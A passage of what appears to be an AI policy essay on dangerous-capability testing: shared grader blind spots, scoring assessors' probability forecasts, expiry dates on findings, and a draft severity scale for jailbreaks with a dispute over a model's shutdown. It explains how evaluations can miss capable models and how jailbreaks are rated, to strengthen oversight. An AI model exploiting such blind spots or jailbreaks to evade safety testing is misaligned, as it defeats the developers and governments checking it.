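In the running example, the first test missed 10 of 50 capable models. Suppose 5 of the 50 use methods that the graders can't recognise. The test misses all 5, plus 5 of the other 45. Those 5 unrecognisable models are a tenth of all capable models but half of the ones the test misses. A repeat with the same graders would miss them again, however accurate it was on the rest.

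For the model with a 3% chance of having the capability, the second test can improve the decision only if it detects at least 71% of the capable models that the first test missed. Below that, the developer should keep the safeguards on even after a clean result. If the second test detects 95% of capable models outside the blind spot and none inside it, its sensitivity falls below 71% once the blind spot covers about a quarter of the capable models that the first test missed.

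Graders who share a blind spot can also repeat a false alarm. If two graders are both impressed by fluent but wrong answers, they will agree that a harmless model is dangerous, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

A second test should therefore have different weaknesses from the first. For a biology model, that could mean trying some of its plans on harmless stand-ins in a laboratory instead of hiring another panel to read them. Testers can also run both tests on a model known to have the capability and check whether the tests miss the same answers. Outside testers help only if they are free to go beyond the company's chosen tests, which would leave them missing many of the same things the company does. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends that policymakers give independent evaluators meaningful access, because access now varies by developer and companies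 often define the scope of the testing themselves.

### Track records and expiry dates

Reporting the probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, can reduce both false reassurance and false alarm because each user can decide how much weight to give each error. But people may trust a probability that may be little better than a guess. Checking assessors' past probabilities against what turned out to be true can help show how far to trust their estimates.

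A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An assessor who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports 10% can expect a score of 0.09. If the same assessor multiplies the odds by five out of caution, the reported probability becomes 36% and the expected score rises to 0.16. Over many forecasts, hidden caution and hidden optimism both show up as worse scores.

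However, the Brier score barely penalises errors in very small probabilities, which are the ones that matter if *R* is high. Reporting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the expected score by less than 1%, though it could reverse the decision about safeguards. The same error worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 25%, because that score penalises assessors heavily for events they had called almost impossible.

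Because a model's true capability often never becomes known, assessors would mostly have to forecast the results of other people's tests. For instance, before AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its hardest network, OpenAI and outside assessors could each have published an estimate of the chance that the model would break into it. But assessors who chose their own questions could choose easy ones.

Even a good estimate becomes outdated. In the running example, a clean result on the test with the lower pass mark left a 0.65% chance of the capability. If better tools for getting work out of the model raise that chance by 0.1 percentage points each month, it will pass the 0.99% break-even point during the fourth month. The developer could set its finding to expire after three months and then test again.

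Expiry dates on test findings reduce false reassurance, and they can also end false alarms if findings of danger expire too. The risk depends on what happens when a finding expires before the model is retested. If safeguards come on automatically, a backlog of tests causes needless restrictions, and if they go off automatically, the backlog exposes people to a model that may still be dangerous. When *R* is high, safeguards should stay on or come on. Under either default, a developer in a hurry may renew an old finding without properly checking it.

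### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute over Fable 5 in June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. When the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first and help governments decide when to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that it was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

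The draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
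- how easily attackers could find it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, and assessors can assign a higher rating but not a lower one.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

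If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's June finding would also have rated CJS-0, because weaker models could find the same flaws. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, or at least shifted the argument to a question that could be tested. But someone would have had to test several other models, and officials acted within a day. The scale also wouldn't have resolved officials' worry about Chinese access to Mythos.

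The rule about zero reduces false alarms but depends on a fair comparison. If testers show the weaker model the faulty code, as Aisle did in its tests of small models, an assessor could wrongly dismiss a dangerous jailbreak. The rule that ratings can only go up guards against underrating a jailbreak but leaves an assessor no way to correct a total that is plainly too high.

Disclosure policies also affect which jailbreaks become known. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic for letting anyone report a Fable 5 jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but objects that the channel covers only cybersecurity and that most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

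Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism, and it is unclear whether any government has agreed to use it. In June the company promised to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. It did not propose a level at which a government should suspend a model, so officials and a developer could agree on a rating of CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to take the model offline.
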